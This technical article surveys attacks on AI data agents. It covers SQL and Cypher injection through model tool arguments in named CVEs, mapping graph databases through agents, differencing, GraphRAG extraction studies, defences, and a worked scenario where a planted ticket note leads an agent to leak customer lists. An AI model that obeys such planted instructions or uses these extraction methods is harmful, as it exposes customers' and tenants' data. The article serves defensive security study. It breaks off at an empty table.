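AnythingLLM, a popular program for chatting with one's own documents, includes an agent that can query a company's databases. One of the agent's tools takes a table name and returns a description of the table's columns. In *I Found a SQL Injection in an AI Agent*, Srivastava traced that name through the code. The model reads the user's question and produces a tool call with a `database_id` and a `table_name`. The tool looked up the `database_id` in the list of configured connections and stopped if it wasn't there, but it pasted the `table_name` unchecked into the SQL for MySQL, PostgreSQL and Microsoft SQL Server.

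Srivastava set up a PostgreSQL database with fake personal records and asked the agent for the schema of a table whose "name" contained a second query. The agent replied with names, social security numbers and card numbers from another table. The PostgreSQL client library also accepted several statements in one string, so Srivastava could create a new table and add a row to it through a tool for describing tables.

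The flaw affects versions up to 1.11.1, according to *AnythingLLM has SQL Injection in Built-in SQL Agent Plugin* (2026), MITRE's entry in the CVE catalogue of publicly known software flaws. The maintainers fixed it in commit 334ce052. They also adjusted Srivastava's original severity score, and the final score was 7.7 out of 10. They pointed out that many models refuse to pass on a malicious argument, that an attacker needs an account when the program has several users, and that someone must have switched on the SQL agent and connected a database. Srivastava accepts this reasoning but does not regard occasional refusals by some models as a security control. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation when it assessed the flaw, only three days after publication.

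The flaw probably gave attackers fewer new options than its severity score suggests. The same agent had another tool that ran any query the model wrote, and the only thing restricting that tool to read-only queries was a sentence in its description. A user who could inject a query through the table name could probably have asked the agent for the same records directly. The flaw would matter more at a company that had restricted the query tool but kept the schema tool because it seemed harmless.

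Srivastava suggests that the developers trusted the table name because it came from the model, and calls such arguments "user input, laundered through a language model". On a website, a reviewer can follow a form field from the browser into a query and see that a stranger controls it. But in AnythingLLM, the table name first appears inside the program, as a separate piece of data in the model's output, so it looks like internal data.

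This is a guess about the developers' thinking, but it is plausible at the support firm. A developer there who builds a web form for serial numbers will use a placeholder in the SQL query out of habit. The same developer may see no need for one in `find_device`, because only the firm's own agent calls that function, even though the serial number comes from the customer in both cases.

### Names need an allow-list

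Placeholders alone would not have fixed all three versions of AnythingLLM's schema tool. For PostgreSQL and SQL Server, the tool searched the database's catalogue, the built-in tables that describe all the others, for rows where `table_name` equalled the requested name. The name is a value in that query, so a placeholder can stand for it. For MySQL, the tool ran `SHOW COLUMNS FROM` followed by the name. A placeholder can't stand for the name in that command because it identifies the table to open.

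A developer can rewrite the MySQL command as a catalogue search, or check the name against an allow-list and reject any name not on it. A SQLite server in the MCP directory Glama uses the database's own catalogue as its allow-list. It searches the catalogue for the requested table name, using a placeholder, and raises an error if no such table exists. It puts the name into the command that describes the table only after this check succeeds.

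The catalogue check blocks ordinary injection, because a string of SQL is not normally the name of a table. An attacker who can create tables might get around it by creating one with a malicious name. The check also doesn't limit which tables the agent can describe, since the catalogue includes every table, even the one holding credentials. If the support firm's developer instead checks names against a list of allowed tables containing only `tickets` and `devices`, the tool rejects both the injected SQL and the request for the credentials table.

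Developers can also use placeholders for values but overlook the names beside them. This happened in the SQLite checkpointer of LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents. Checkpointers save an agent's state, including the conversation so far, so that a program can resume a task or look back at earlier steps. A program can search the saved states with a filter such as `customer = 4182`, in which `customer` is the key and `4182` the value. The SQLite checkpointer used a placeholder for the value but pasted the key into the SQL statement, according to the maintainers' advisory, *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (OSV, 2025). An attacker who controlled the key could add a condition that was true for every row and retrieve every saved state, which at the support firm would include other customers' conversations.

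In this statement, the key was part of a quoted string specifying where SQLite should look inside the metadata, although it resembles a column name. SQLite accepts a placeholder for such a string, so a developer could have parameterised the key too. Whether an input needs an allow-list depends on its position in the SQL, whatever the developer calls it.

MITRE's *LangGraph SQLite Checkpoint is vulnerable to SQL Injection via metadata filter key* (2025) gives the LangGraph flaw, CVE-2025-67644, a severity of 7.3. Version 3.0.1 of `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` fixes it. The flaw affects applications that run their own server with this checkpointer, let users fetch saved states, and accept filter keys from people they don't trust. Customers of LangSmith Deployment, the managed alternative, were not exposed. In the advisory's example, the key comes straight from a web request. A model would supply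 the key only if the developer let the agent choose its own filters.

The maintainers add that users who are allowed to choose any filter key probably already have legitimate access to the database, in which case the flaw gives them no new rights. But they acknowledge that the flaw can bypass filters that an application uses to keep users' data apart. This second point matters more for a company that keeps many tenants' data in one database.

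The MCP server for Apache Doris, an analytics database, had a similar gap, though it was much more elaborate. Its code verified each user's identity, assigned a clearance level and validated every query. However, the tool that ran queries also took a database name, which the code put in front of the query without checking. Researchers at the security company Akamai found that an attacker could put whole SQL statements in the name. The validator made this worse by checking only the first part of the query. The flaw, CVE-2025-66335, affects versions up to 0.6, and Apache issued a patch on 30 December 2025.

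Akamai found this flaw while reviewing about 300 official MCP servers with an automated, AI-supported tool, and reported vulnerabilities of various kinds in three of them. Three in about 300 is a poor estimate of how common such flaws are, because an automated review can miss many. Less obvious arguments can also carry SQL. OSV's *sqlite-mcp has an Injection issue* (2026) records a case in a small project, sqlite-mcp, where the vulnerable argument was the name of an output file. Versions up to 0.1.0 have the flaw, and commit a5580cb fixes it.

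### Anthropic's SQLite server

Anthropic published a reference MCP server for SQLite to show developers how to connect a model to a database. PyPI's *A simple SQLite MCP server* describes one tool that runs whole queries and another, `describe-table`, that takes only a table name. The anonymous article *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check* quotes a line of the server's code that pastes this name into a command. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* is better documented but mainly covers the query tool.

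In Trend Micro's example, a customer uses a web form to submit a support ticket with SQL in its body. When the body becomes part of the statement that stores the ticket, the SQL closes the intended entry early and creates a second ticket, which the attacker has written and marked "open". That status lets it skip any screening for prompt injection that the company applies to pending tickets. A support agent later reads the ticket, follows the instructions inside and emails a file of customer data to the attacker. SQL injection therefore delivers the prompt injection, the reverse of the job marketplace attacks, where prompt injection led to harmful SQL.

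Trend Micro advises developers to use placeholders, reject any query that contains a semicolon and restrict table names to an allow-list. Its sample patch lets the model send a query and a separate list of values. This protects the ticket system only if the model puts the ticket's body in that list. The model could still paste the body into the query or write a harmful query of its own. A safer tool would contain a fixed statement for storing tickets and accept only the ticket's fields as arguments.

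There is no official fixed version, so anyone who runs a copy of the SQLite server has to repair or replace it. Anthropic had archived the server on 29 May 2025, and when Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June, Anthropic replied that an archived demonstration was out of scope. It had clearly labelled the code as unsuitable for production. By then developers had forked or copied it more than 5,000 times. Trend Micro thinks many of those copies are probably in production, but the number of copies doesn't show how many people use them. Datadog Security Labs found that the package for Anthropic's PostgreSQL server still had 21,000 weekly downloads after it was deprecated, so some developers clearly keep using a reference server after its maker abandons it.

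### Similarity searches that run as SQL

A developer who has been careful with every SQL tool may still overlook the search over help articles, because the developer may never see its query. But many vector stores are part of an SQL database or have a query language modelled on SQL. When the support firm's agent searches for articles about card readers, the software may run the earlier pgvector query with a filter added:

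```sql
SELECT title, body FROM help_articles
WHERE product = 'card reader'
ORDER BY embedding <-> '[0.12, -0.40, 0.88]' LIMIT 5;
```

The user's question can't inject SQL through the embedding, which is a list of numbers, but the filter on `product` is still text. LlamaIndex has a component that lets the model choose such filters based on the user's question, so an attacker who influences the question may also influence the filter.

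MITRE's *SQL Injection in run-llama/llama_index* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-1793, describes SQL injection flaws in several of the packages that connect LlamaIndex to vector stores. An attacker could use them to read and write data, possibly including other users' data, depending on how a web application uses the library. The severity score is 9.8 out of 10, but an application that never passes outside text to the vulnerable functions would be much less exposed.

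The security company Miggo traces the flaws to code that pasted table names, field names, document IDs, filter values and search terms into queries. Table and field names needed validation, but ordinary placeholders could have handled many of the other inputs. The repairs used placeholders where the store supported them, name checks, and functions that clean or escape dangerous characters. Escaping is the weakest of these methods because the developer has to get the rules right for each database. In the LangGraph release that fixed the filter keys, the maintainers replaced some of their hand-written escaping with placeholders.

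MITRE lists LlamaIndex versions before 0.12.28 as affected, but LlamaIndex's changelog for 1 April 2025 shows that the fixes were in eight separate packages. The fixed versions are 0.2.1 for Oracle, 0.2.2 for Nile, 0.3.1 for Couchbase, Jaguar, Lantern and SingleStoreDB, 0.3.3 for Deep Lake and 0.4.1 for ClickHouse. MITRE's listing could mislead a developer into updating only the core package to 0.12.28, which would leave the vulnerable code in place if, for example, the ClickHouse package is still an older version.

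## How a graph database can be mapped through an agent

An attacker can also learn a great deal from read-only queries that an employee might run on any day. Graph reconnaissance means using repeated queries to learn a graph database's structure, notable nodes and connecting paths. The phrase is descriptive rather than an established term, and researchers who study parts of the problem write about "subgraph reconstruction" or "knowledge graph extraction" instead.

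### From labels to paths

Suppose an attacker has taken over a junior employee's account at the support firm and can ask its data agent questions. The attacker doesn't yet know what the firm's graph contains.

The attacker first asks the agent for the labels, which give the kind of thing each node represents, and the relationship types, such as `HOLDS` and `MANAGES`. The attacker then asks for counts. If the graph has 6,000 devices, 400 staff and only 12 administrators, the attacker knows to look at the administrators first.

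The third stage is to find highly connected nodes. The agent might write this query:

```
MATCH (s:Staff)-[:MANAGES]->(a:Account)
RETURN s.name, count(a) AS accounts
ORDER BY accounts DESC LIMIT 5
```

The list shows an attacker which five people's logins would be most useful to steal, but a manager might ask for the same list to share out work more evenly.

The attacker then picks one person and asks for that person's neighbours, meaning every node one relationship away. These might include accounts, a laptop and a line manager. An attacker who already has a target can start with this step. Finally, the attacker asks how two nodes are connected. The answer might be that a contractor who is easy to reach by phone shares a laptop with the administrator responsible for a bank's account.

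An agent makes mapping a graph database easier because the attacker doesn't need to know Cypher, the query language. They can ask "How is this contractor connected to that account?" and the agent can try one pattern after another until it finds a path. The graph also stores each connection explicitly, with a name. In a relational database, someone would first have to work out which columns join the tables to follow the same path.

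### What the agent gives away at the start

The first stage may take only one question, because the model gets the graph's labels and relationship types from its prompt or a tool, as it does with a relational database's schema. *Ask Safely* (Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2025) describes a system that puts the schema in the prompt and translates questions about films into Cypher. Its graph covers 16,427 films, but the schema takes up fewer than 500 tokens, so an agent could repeat all of it in one short answer.

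Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot consider this acceptable because schemas "seldom contain sensitive information". They designed their system to keep the data away from an outside model provider, and they accept that it is unsuitable when the schema contains something like a trade secret. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*, are more worried about schemas, since a company's choice of entities and relationships reflects how it understands its business and can be valuable to a competitor. A schema can also reveal a secret by itself. If the support firm's graph had a relationship type called `UNDER_INVESTIGATION_BY`, an attacker would learn that the firm keeps records of investigations before seeing any nodes.

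One remedy is to show the model only the part of the schema that the current user may access. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot suggest this but leave it largely to future work. They overstate its effect when they expect it to ensure that the model never writes a query for anything outside the user's rights. A user can mention a label that the model hasn't seen, and the model may put it in the query anyway. An attacker would have to guess the label, but the database still has to reject the query if the guess is right.

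### Why a relationship can be sensitive when its nodes are not

The support firm may list its staff on its website, and Harlow Dental may advertise that it is a customer. But somebody who also learns which staff member manages Harlow Dental's account can impersonate that person on the phone and ask for a password.

Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot point out that even a question can reveal a relationship. Asking which films Will Smith and Martin Lawrence made together, other than *Bad Boys*, reveals that they have worked together. This is harmless for two film stars, but a similar question about two companies could disclose a merger. Song and colleagues give examples from business and medicine: which employee can approve a sensitive action, which drugs a patient takes, and who ultimately benefits from a company's profits. In each case the secret is the link between nodes, which a company can easily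 miss if it classifies its data one node at a time, marking some customers as confidential and others as public.

### How far a row limit helps

Many programs limit how many rows an agent can fetch at once. To see how much this helps, suppose the support firm's graph has 10,000 nodes with 8 neighbours each, and the program returns at most 100 rows per answer.

An attacker can list every node in a graph by asking the agent for the first 100, then the next 100, and so on. For a graph of 10,000 nodes, this takes 10,000 / 100 = 100 queries. If each node has an average of 8 relationships, the graph has 10,000 × 8 / 2 = 40,000 relationships, because each one joins two nodes. Retrieving them 100 at a time takes another 400 queries. At ten queries a minute, the attacker can map the whole graph in 50 minutes.

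An attacker interested in one person can instead work outwards from that person's node, which has 8 neighbours. Each neighbour also has 8 neighbours, but one of them is the starting node, so each leads to at most 7 new nodes. That gives up to 8 × 7 = 56 new nodes at the second hop and 56 × 7 = 392 at the third.

| Hops from the first node | New nodes at most | Total nodes at most | Queries needed, one node at a time |
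|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 56 | 65 | 9 |
| 3 | 392 | 457 | 65 |
| 4 | 2,744 | 3,201 | 457 |

Three hops therefore reach at most 1 + 8 + 56 + 392 = 457 nodes, or 4.6% of the graph. The real number would be lower because people who work together tend to share accounts and devices, so the attacker would often reach the same nodes again. If the attacker asks about one node at a time, this takes 65 queries. If the agent accepts a single pattern that covers all three hops, the 456 new nodes fit into five answers.

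Suppose the firm now cuts the limit to 10 rows. Listing every node and relationship then takes 5,000 queries instead of 500, or a little over eight hours at ten queries a minute. That is an obstacle to someone typing by hand, but a script could finish overnight. The stricter limit has no effect on an attacker who asks about one node at a time, because 8 neighbours still fit into one answer. It also does little against the second and third stages. A count of all the devices returns one row, however many devices the database reads to produce it.

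The arithmetic assumes that the agent's login can read the whole graph, that the agent pages through it in a consistent order, and that every node has the same number of neighbours. In a real graph, a few nodes might have thousands. Listing 5,000 neighbours would take 50 answers at 100 rows each, but a node with that many neighbours also shortens paths through the graph, because it puts thousands of others within two hops of each other.

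### Cypher injection

If the agent's login can write to the database, the attacker can also use the map to choose what to change or delete. Cypher injection is the graph equivalent of SQL injection, and it can happen without a language model. Neo4j's *Advisories* lists a high-severity case in Spring Data Neo4j, a Java library, where an attacker could inject Cypher through the part of a custom query that sets the sort order. Versions 8.0.9 and 8.1.3 fix it.

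In CVE-2024-8309, by contrast, the model writes the statement, as in prompt-to-SQL injection, so the attacker's text has no fixed, developer-written statement to break out of. The flaw affects `GraphCypherQAChain`, the Cypher counterpart of LangChain's single-query SQL design. *CVE-2024-8309 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, calls it "SQL injection through prompt injection", although the query language is Cypher. An attacker could use a prompt to make the model write a query that reads another tenant's data, alters relationships or deletes the entire graph.

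The bug-reporting platform huntr.dev, which published the flaw, scored its severity at 4.9 out of 10, while NVD scored it at 9.8. Red Hat, which makes a widely used version of Linux, also lists a score of 4.9 in *CVE-2024-8309* and rates the impact as low.

| | NVD | huntr.dev and Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Where the attacker must be | Anywhere on the network | On the local system |
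| Difficulty of the attack | Low | High |
| Harm to secrecy, accuracy and availability of data | High | Low |

Red Hat chose its rating because LangChain's documentation explicitly required developers to restrict the login with role-based access control, and because an attack is possible only if someone has connected the component to a page or service that accepts text from users. The lower score therefore fits a developer who has followed the documentation, and the higher one fits a public chatbot whose login is unrestricted. The main disagreement is over whether deployers were responsible for restricting the login or LangChain should have shipped something safer.

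Red Hat's argument is reasonable for assigning blame, but it is a poor guide to the danger a particular company faces. A component that answers users' questions has to accept text from them, so an exposed chat window is hard to treat as an unusual condition. A company that gave the component a login with full rights should assume the higher score, regardless of the instructions in the documentation.

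Neither NVD nor OSV clearly identifies a fixed release. NVD lists only LangChain 0.2.5 as affected and links to a patch, commit c2a3021. OSV's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024) also gives 0.2.5 as the last affected version, but its list of affected releases continues to 0.2.16. Version 0.2.6 may therefore still be vulnerable, so it is safer to check that the installed release includes the commit. The database login still needs restricting after the update, because the model still writes the queries.

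### Learning without reading

A restricted login stops the agent from returning certain data, but an attacker can sometimes infer that data from error messages and refusals. If the agent reports that a label called `Lawsuit` doesn't exist, the attacker learns little, but "permission denied" confirms that the firm records lawsuits in its graph. An agent that replies "I can't discuss the investigation into that employee" also confirms that the investigation exists.

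Counts can reveal exact values. Suppose the support firm hides each customer's credit limit, but the agent will still count the customers whose limit is above a given figure. The attacker asks how many customers named Harlow Dental have a limit above £5,000, and the answer is either 0 or 1. If the limit is a whole number of pounds between £1 and £10,000, either answer rules out half the possible values. Repeating this finds the exact limit in at most 14 questions, because 14 halvings can distinguish 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 values. If the attacker can only test whether the limit equals a particular figure, it could take nearly 10,000 questions.

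Databases can have this weakness even when the company has set the permissions correctly. CVE-2025-12738, which Neo4j describes as "Enumeration of restricted property value", affected the Enterprise edition of its database. An attacker enumerates a value by trying candidates until a response reveals the right one. Neo4j rated the flaw low severity and fixed it in versions 5.26.17 and 2025.11.2. A flaw like this is tedious to exploit by hand, but an agent that runs queries in a loop could try the candidates for the attacker.

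### Subtracting one answer from another

An attacker can also combine answers that are harmless on their own. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a data agent is allowed to report total tax but not the tax any individual paid. The attacker asks for the total over all regions, then for the total over all regions except North, where only one taxpayer lives. If the first answer is £48,210,000 and the second is £48,137,500, that taxpayer paid £72,500. Researchers knew about this technique, called differencing, long before language models.

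Refusing any total that covers too few people doesn't prevent differencing here, because each of the two totals may cover thousands of taxpayers. The program would have to detect that the two groups differ by one person, which it can't do by checking one query at a time. Differencing works the same way on a graph. An attacker who is allowed to see only the total number of `MANAGES` relationships can request it again with one employee left out, and the difference is the number of accounts that employee manages.

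Wang and colleagues included two versions of this attack in their tests of six data agents. In the stepwise version, the attacker chooses each query and combines the answers. In the autonomous version, the attacker gives the agent one high-level task, and the agent plans the queries and combines the answers itself.

| System | Stepwise | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents | 8% to 44% | 20% to 40% |
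| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks Genie | 0% | 4% |

The commercial products did better, but the exact rates are uncertain because 12% is only three successes out of 25 and 4% is only one. A success could again be any unauthorised effect, not necessarily a fully reconstructed record. The databases were relational, so the rates could be different on a graph database.

The choice of model mattered more for autonomous attacks than for stepwise ones. On DB-GPT, autonomous attacks succeeded 40% of the time with DeepSeek V3.2, but only 4% to 8% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stepwise attacks still succeeded 16% to 32% of the time with those three models. A likely reason is that a model can recognise a suspicious goal when it has to plan the whole task, but an attacker who splits up the task never has to state the goal.

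Wang and colleagues attribute the stepwise attacks to a lack of controls on what leaves the database. They mention minimum group sizes, query limits, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer so that one person's data hardly changes it. They also recommend tracking what the agent discloses over a whole session. An attacker could avoid detection within a single session by asking for one total today and the other tomorrow. To prevent this, the company would have to keep a record for each user, and two users who cooperate could still evade that control.

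### Experiments on GraphRAG systems

Most of the direct evidence on mapping a graph through a language model comes from GraphRAG (graph retrieval-augmented generation) systems, which retrieve part of a knowledge graph and give it to a model as background for an answer. Often, a model has built the graph from documents such as emails by identifying people, organisations and other entities and the relationships between them.

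In the usual design, the program uses vector search to find the entities closest to the question and adds them to the prompt along with the relationships around them. The model writes no queries, so an attacker can't page through the nodes. The attacker has to get the model to repeat what the program retrieved, then ask about something else so that the program retrieves a different part of the graph.

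Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built one graph from 5,000 emails from the energy company Enron and another from 5,000 conversations between doctors and patients. They sent 250 queries in each test. In the worst case, Microsoft's GraphRAG software running the model Qwen-Turbo on the emails disclosed an average of 73.6% of the retrieved entities and 74.0% of the retrieved relationships per answer. With an ordinary text-retrieval system, the same model disclosed 10.2% and 6.3%.

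These percentages are shares of what the program retrieved for each question, which is a small part of the graph. Liu and colleagues also measured how much of the whole graph the attacker collected. In a test on the medical graph, the attacker had collected about 5% of all entities after 50 queries and over 27% after 250. The total grew roughly in proportion to the number of queries, with no sign that new entities were running out.

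The amount of data extracted depended heavily on the wording of the request. In a targeted attack on the emails, Liu and colleagues got about 1% of the retrieved entities when they asked only for the context, and 73.6% when they asked specifically for entities and relationships with full descriptions. A company that tests its system with one crude request could easily conclude that it is safe.

Song and colleagues tried to extract a chosen entity's relationships from a system whose prompt forbids the model to reveal its data or the structure of the graph. This ban blocked most simple requests. In the tests on the emails, GPT-4o-mini refused nearly every attempt for five of the six older attack prompts. The new attack, GRASP, presents the request as a routine data-processing job and changes its approach when the answers contain nothing new.

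GRASP targeted 50 entities from each of two graphs, using at most 10 queries per entity. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines the share of reported relationships that are real with the share of real relationships that the attack found. A relationship counted only if its type and direction were also correct. The best score was 82.9 out of 100, on the email graph with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the worst was 51.4, on the medical graph with GPT-4o-mini. The newer models were generally less secure in this test because they followed the attacker's formatting instructions more accurately.

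An attacker may not need all ten queries. On the emails with GPT-4o-mini, GRASP scored 63.2 with three queries and 65.6 with ten. The attacker also doesn't need to know any names in advance. Song and colleagues used 29 queries to collect 779 possible entities, 700 of them real, and their attack on those entities scored 54.9.

GRASP also continued outwards from the neighbours it had found. Starting from the 50 entities, it correctly identified 2,754 relationships at the second hop and 23,916 at the third, the same rapid growth as in the support firm's graph. Mistakes also accumulated, and the score fell to 52.5 and then 33.8. An attacker who reads the graph through a model's descriptions has to deal with invented relationships, whereas one whose agent runs Cypher gets rows straight from the database.

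*GraphSteal* (Gu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recovery rates. The attacker asks about everything connected to one entity, adds the newly named entities to a queue, and repeats the question for each of them. Across three models, this recovered 89% to 96% of the nodes in hospital records and in Freebase, a general collection of facts. One of the two systems attacked was closer to a data agent, with a model that explores the graph step by step, and it was only slightly harder to map.

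However, they first split each large graph into smaller pieces, which in the hospital data were built around individual patients. Recovering 90% of one patient's records is a serious breach, but a much smaller one than recovering 90% of a hospital's graph. On pieces with more than 5,000 nodes, the share of recovered nodes fell to about 63%. It also fell when the nodes had more than about eight neighbours on average, because the list of neighbours no longer fitted in the model's input. The support firm's graph, with 10,000 nodes and 8 neighbours each, would be among the harder targets.

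The attacks also missed some relationships because GraphRAG rarely ranked them high enough to retrieve. In one test on the emails, GRASP found 54.1% of the 634 relationships around its 50 targets, and about 30% were out of reach of every attack that Song and colleagues tried. Most of these were low-ranked, minor relationships of highly connected entities. The ranking gives GraphRAG some accidental protection that an agent writing its own Cypher queries lacks, because the agent can request the next page of results.

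Mapping what they discover also helps attackers when the target system has no graph. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes an attack on ordinary text retrieval. The attack builds its own graph of the entities it discovers and uses the gaps to choose the next question. This covered the hidden documents with fewer queries than attacks that followed keywords or continued from the last answer.

### Which defences slowed the extraction

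Song and colleagues tested GRASP against a wide range of defences. The table gives GRASP's F1 score on the emails with GPT-4o-mini, so a lower score means a better defence.

| Defence | F1 score of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1 |
| Prompt that forbids revealing the data or the graph's structure | 65.6 |
| Limit of 10 queries a minute, with near-identical queries blocked | 65.2 |
| OpenAI's filter for harmful content | 65.2 |
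| Prompt that tells the model to reject extraction attempts | 60.1 |
| Second model that judges the intent of each query | 51.8 |
| Classifier trained on older extraction attacks | 48.2 |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | 47.1 |
| Removing records that don't closely match the question | 42.9 |
| Masking names, email addresses and similar details | 40.5 |
| Decoy columns in the retrieved data | 14.5 |

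The rate limit failed because GRASP needs so few queries that it stayed below the limit. It also put harmless questions between the attacking ones. The classifier made no errors on its validation data, which contained the older attack prompts, but it blocked only 25.9% of GRASP's queries.

Filtering the retrieved data worked better than judging the question, because the model can't reveal data it doesn't receive. But strict filtering also makes the system less useful. When Liu and colleagues required a very close match between the question and the retrieved data, the program retrieved almost nothing for most questions, and the model had to answer from general knowledge. Summarising the data before passing it to the model reduced leaks when the attacker would take any data, but could increase them when the attacker wanted a specific detail, because the summary might highlight it.

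Decoys had by far the largest effect. The program adds two columns of false entity names to the table of relationships and tells the model to ignore them. The model mostly does so in ordinary use, and the quality of its answers hardly changed. But an attacker who asks for the entities in each relationship tends to get the false ones.

The low score makes this defence look stronger than it is. With another model, Qwen3 30B, Song and colleagues combined the decoys with two other measures and reduced the score to 14.8. The attack still recovered 51.5% of the real relationships, though it reported around ten false ones for each real one it found. An attacker who can check the list against another source, such as a staff directory, may be able to identify the real ones. Someone who learns how the decoys work could also ask for the other columns. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) proposes a related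 defence that adds false information to a company's knowledge graph so that a stolen copy loses its value. This makes sense against a competitor who wants to reuse the whole graph, but it does less to protect a patient whose real diagnosis is in the copy.

Gu and colleagues found that capping the length of answers reduced what their attack recovered, especially from large graphs with highly connected nodes. The cap had less effect on small graphs, where a short answer can list every neighbour. An attacker can always ask the model to continue, so the cap has the same weakness as a row limit. Gu and colleagues suggest that companies also look for users whose questions move systematically from each node to its neighbours, but they did not test this. It would target the mapping itself, which no single query reveals. However, the attacker could hide the pattern among ordinary questions, as GRASP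 did to get past the rate limit, and a support worker tracing a fault from a customer to an account to a device produces much the same pattern.

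## Why connecting the stores widens an attack

A company can secure its tables, articles and graph separately and still expose data when it connects all three to one agent. Text from one store can change the queries the agent sends to another, and a harmless search result can lead the agent to records that the user has no right to see. The causes are a shared login, a shared model context, names that appear in several stores, query languages nested inside one another, and write access.

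### One attack across three stores

Suppose the support firm's agent also turns resolved tickets into help articles. An attacker signs up as a small customer and files a ticket about a card reader that won't pair. The ticket contains a working fix, followed by a note that resembles a recall procedure. According to the note, anyone who handles this card reader model should list the other customers who own one, and their account managers, on the attacker's ticket.

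The agent writes an article from the ticket and copies the note into it. Weeks later, a staff member asks how to fix Harlow Dental's card reader, and the vector search returns that article because it closely matches the question. The agent follows the note, finds the card reader model in the graph and lists the customers and staff connected to it. It then posts the list as a comment on the attacker's ticket, where the attacker can read it.

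| Step | Store | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker files a ticket with a fix and a planted note | Relational | Any customer can file a ticket |
| The agent turns the ticket into a help article | Relational to vector | Write access |
| A staff member's question retrieves the article, and the agent follows the note | Vector | Shared model context |
| The agent finds the card reader model in the graph | Vector to graph | A name that appears in both stores |
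| The agent reads customers and staff connected to that model | Graph | Shared login |
| The agent posts the list on the attacker's ticket | Graph to relational | Write access |

A similar attack can work inside one database, as the Supabase demonstration showed. The extra stores make this one last longer, because the article remains after the firm closes the ticket. They also widen its reach, because the graph connects customers who share only a card reader.

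### A shared login

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent for a data dictionary with sample rows from every tax table. The agent opens a table of taxpayers' personal details that the user's account cannot read. The user doesn't have to trick the model, because the request sounds like routine documentation and the agent's service account has the necessary rights.

Some developers give an agent a login with broad database access and try to limit its use with rules in the prompt. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes an attack that bypassed such rules in Pandora, a proof-of-concept agent that answers questions from a sample database. Pandora uses one prompt to classify each question and another to turn it into SQL, and both prohibit access to restricted tables. A direct request for employee records failed. The attacker then supplied several invented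 questions and answers that linked the logged-in user's name to restricted tables, and repeatedly claimed that all the data contained that name. The model treated the user as authorized to see those tables and wrote the query. Pandora's login could already read the employee records, so the attacker only had to get past the prompts.

In a unified data environment, this problem can occur in every store, and the same fact is often in more than one, so it is only as well protected as its least protected copy. For example, the name of Harlow Dental's account manager might appear in a ticket, a help article and the graph. If the firm restricts the tickets table but the agent's graph login can read everything, the attacker can ask a question that the agent will answer from the graph.

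### A shared model context

The agent adds results from every store to the same context, so text from one store can shape its next query to another or its use of a different tool. In Park's second attack on Pandora, a customer service worker asks for a summary of a customer's purchases. The record includes text that the attacker entered earlier, for example as delivery instructions. The model sends staff a phishing email that looks like a notice from the company's IT security team, instead of summarising the purchases. The database query is legitimate, and the harm comes from the email tool.

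Planted text can mislead an agent without containing an instruction, by stating a false fact that the agent uses in its analysis. Suppose a comment on the revenue column says to use the stored amount, but a planted file says that all revenue must be multiplied by 1.5. Wang and colleagues found that agents often have no rule for choosing between such sources, so an agent may follow the file and report an inflated figure.

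They tested this by planting false rules in documents that contradicted the structured data. An attack succeeded if the agent's figure was within 10% of the attacker's target. The table compares these results with those from planting the falsehood in a database field, such as a column comment or an analyst's note. Each rate is based on 25 attempts.

| System | False rule in a document | False fact in a database field |
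|---|---|---|
| Databricks Genie | 80% | 24% |
| BigQuery | 84% | 8% |
| DeepAnalyze | 100% | 40% |
| DB-GPT | 52% | 16% |
| LAMBDA | 16% | 8% |
| DataInterpreter | 0% | 0% |

Greater trust in documents explains only part of the gap between the columns. False facts in database fields often failed because the agents never retrieved those fields. BigQuery also received its documents as plain text, bypassing the product's own extraction step, so its 84% applies only once the document has reached the agent. DataInterpreter's result was zero mostly because it failed to connect to the database.

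The preference for documents also depends on the model. DB-GPT's rate was 52% with DeepSeek V3.2 but between 8% and 12% with three other models. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that data agents have no universal preference for one type of data. They recommend that developers track the source of each piece of evidence and state which sources take priority.

But a company can't assume that its own records will override a stranger's document. At the support firm, an attacker might plant a help article stating that two customer numbers belong to the same business. An agent that relies on this claim could include both numbers in the query condition that separates one customer's tickets from another's. The article would contain no command for a prompt injection filter to detect. Wang and colleagues measured wrong figures rather than leaks of this kind, so their rates don't show how often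 this attack would work.

### From a search result into another tenant's data

The vector store and the graph usually describe many of the same things. For example, a ticket may mention a card reader model that has its own node in the graph. Hybrid retrieval systems use this overlap to answer questions that need several linked facts. A vector search finds a few relevant passages, then the program goes to the graph nodes for the people, products and companies mentioned in them and retrieves whatever is nearby. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) shows that this step can expose another tenant's data even without an attack.

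Suppose the support firm adds its tickets to both stores, and Harlow Dental asks about its card reader. The vector search checks who owns each ticket and returns only Harlow Dental's. The program then follows the graph from one of those tickets to the card reader model, and from there to every other ticket that mentions the model. These can include other customers' tickets, two hops from Harlow Dental's own.

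The firm can label each ticket with the customer who owns it, but the card reader model belongs to no single customer. Thornton finds that systems typically leave such shared nodes without an owner and don't check access again after passing through them. The graph software is another confused deputy because it can read everything but acts for a user who can't.

Thornton measures the problem as "retrieval pivot risk", the share of queries that retrieve at least one item the user isn't allowed to see, either because it belongs to another tenant or because it exceeds the user's clearance. In the main test, 334 of 350 ordinary questions (95.4%) retrieved such an item. The test used 1,000 artificial company documents belonging to four tenants. Thornton then repeated it on 50,000 Enron emails, with five departments as tenants, and on the annual reports of 20 companies, with four industries as tenants.

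| Data | Risk with vector search alone | Risk with graph expansion | Unauthorised items per query |
|---|---|---|---|
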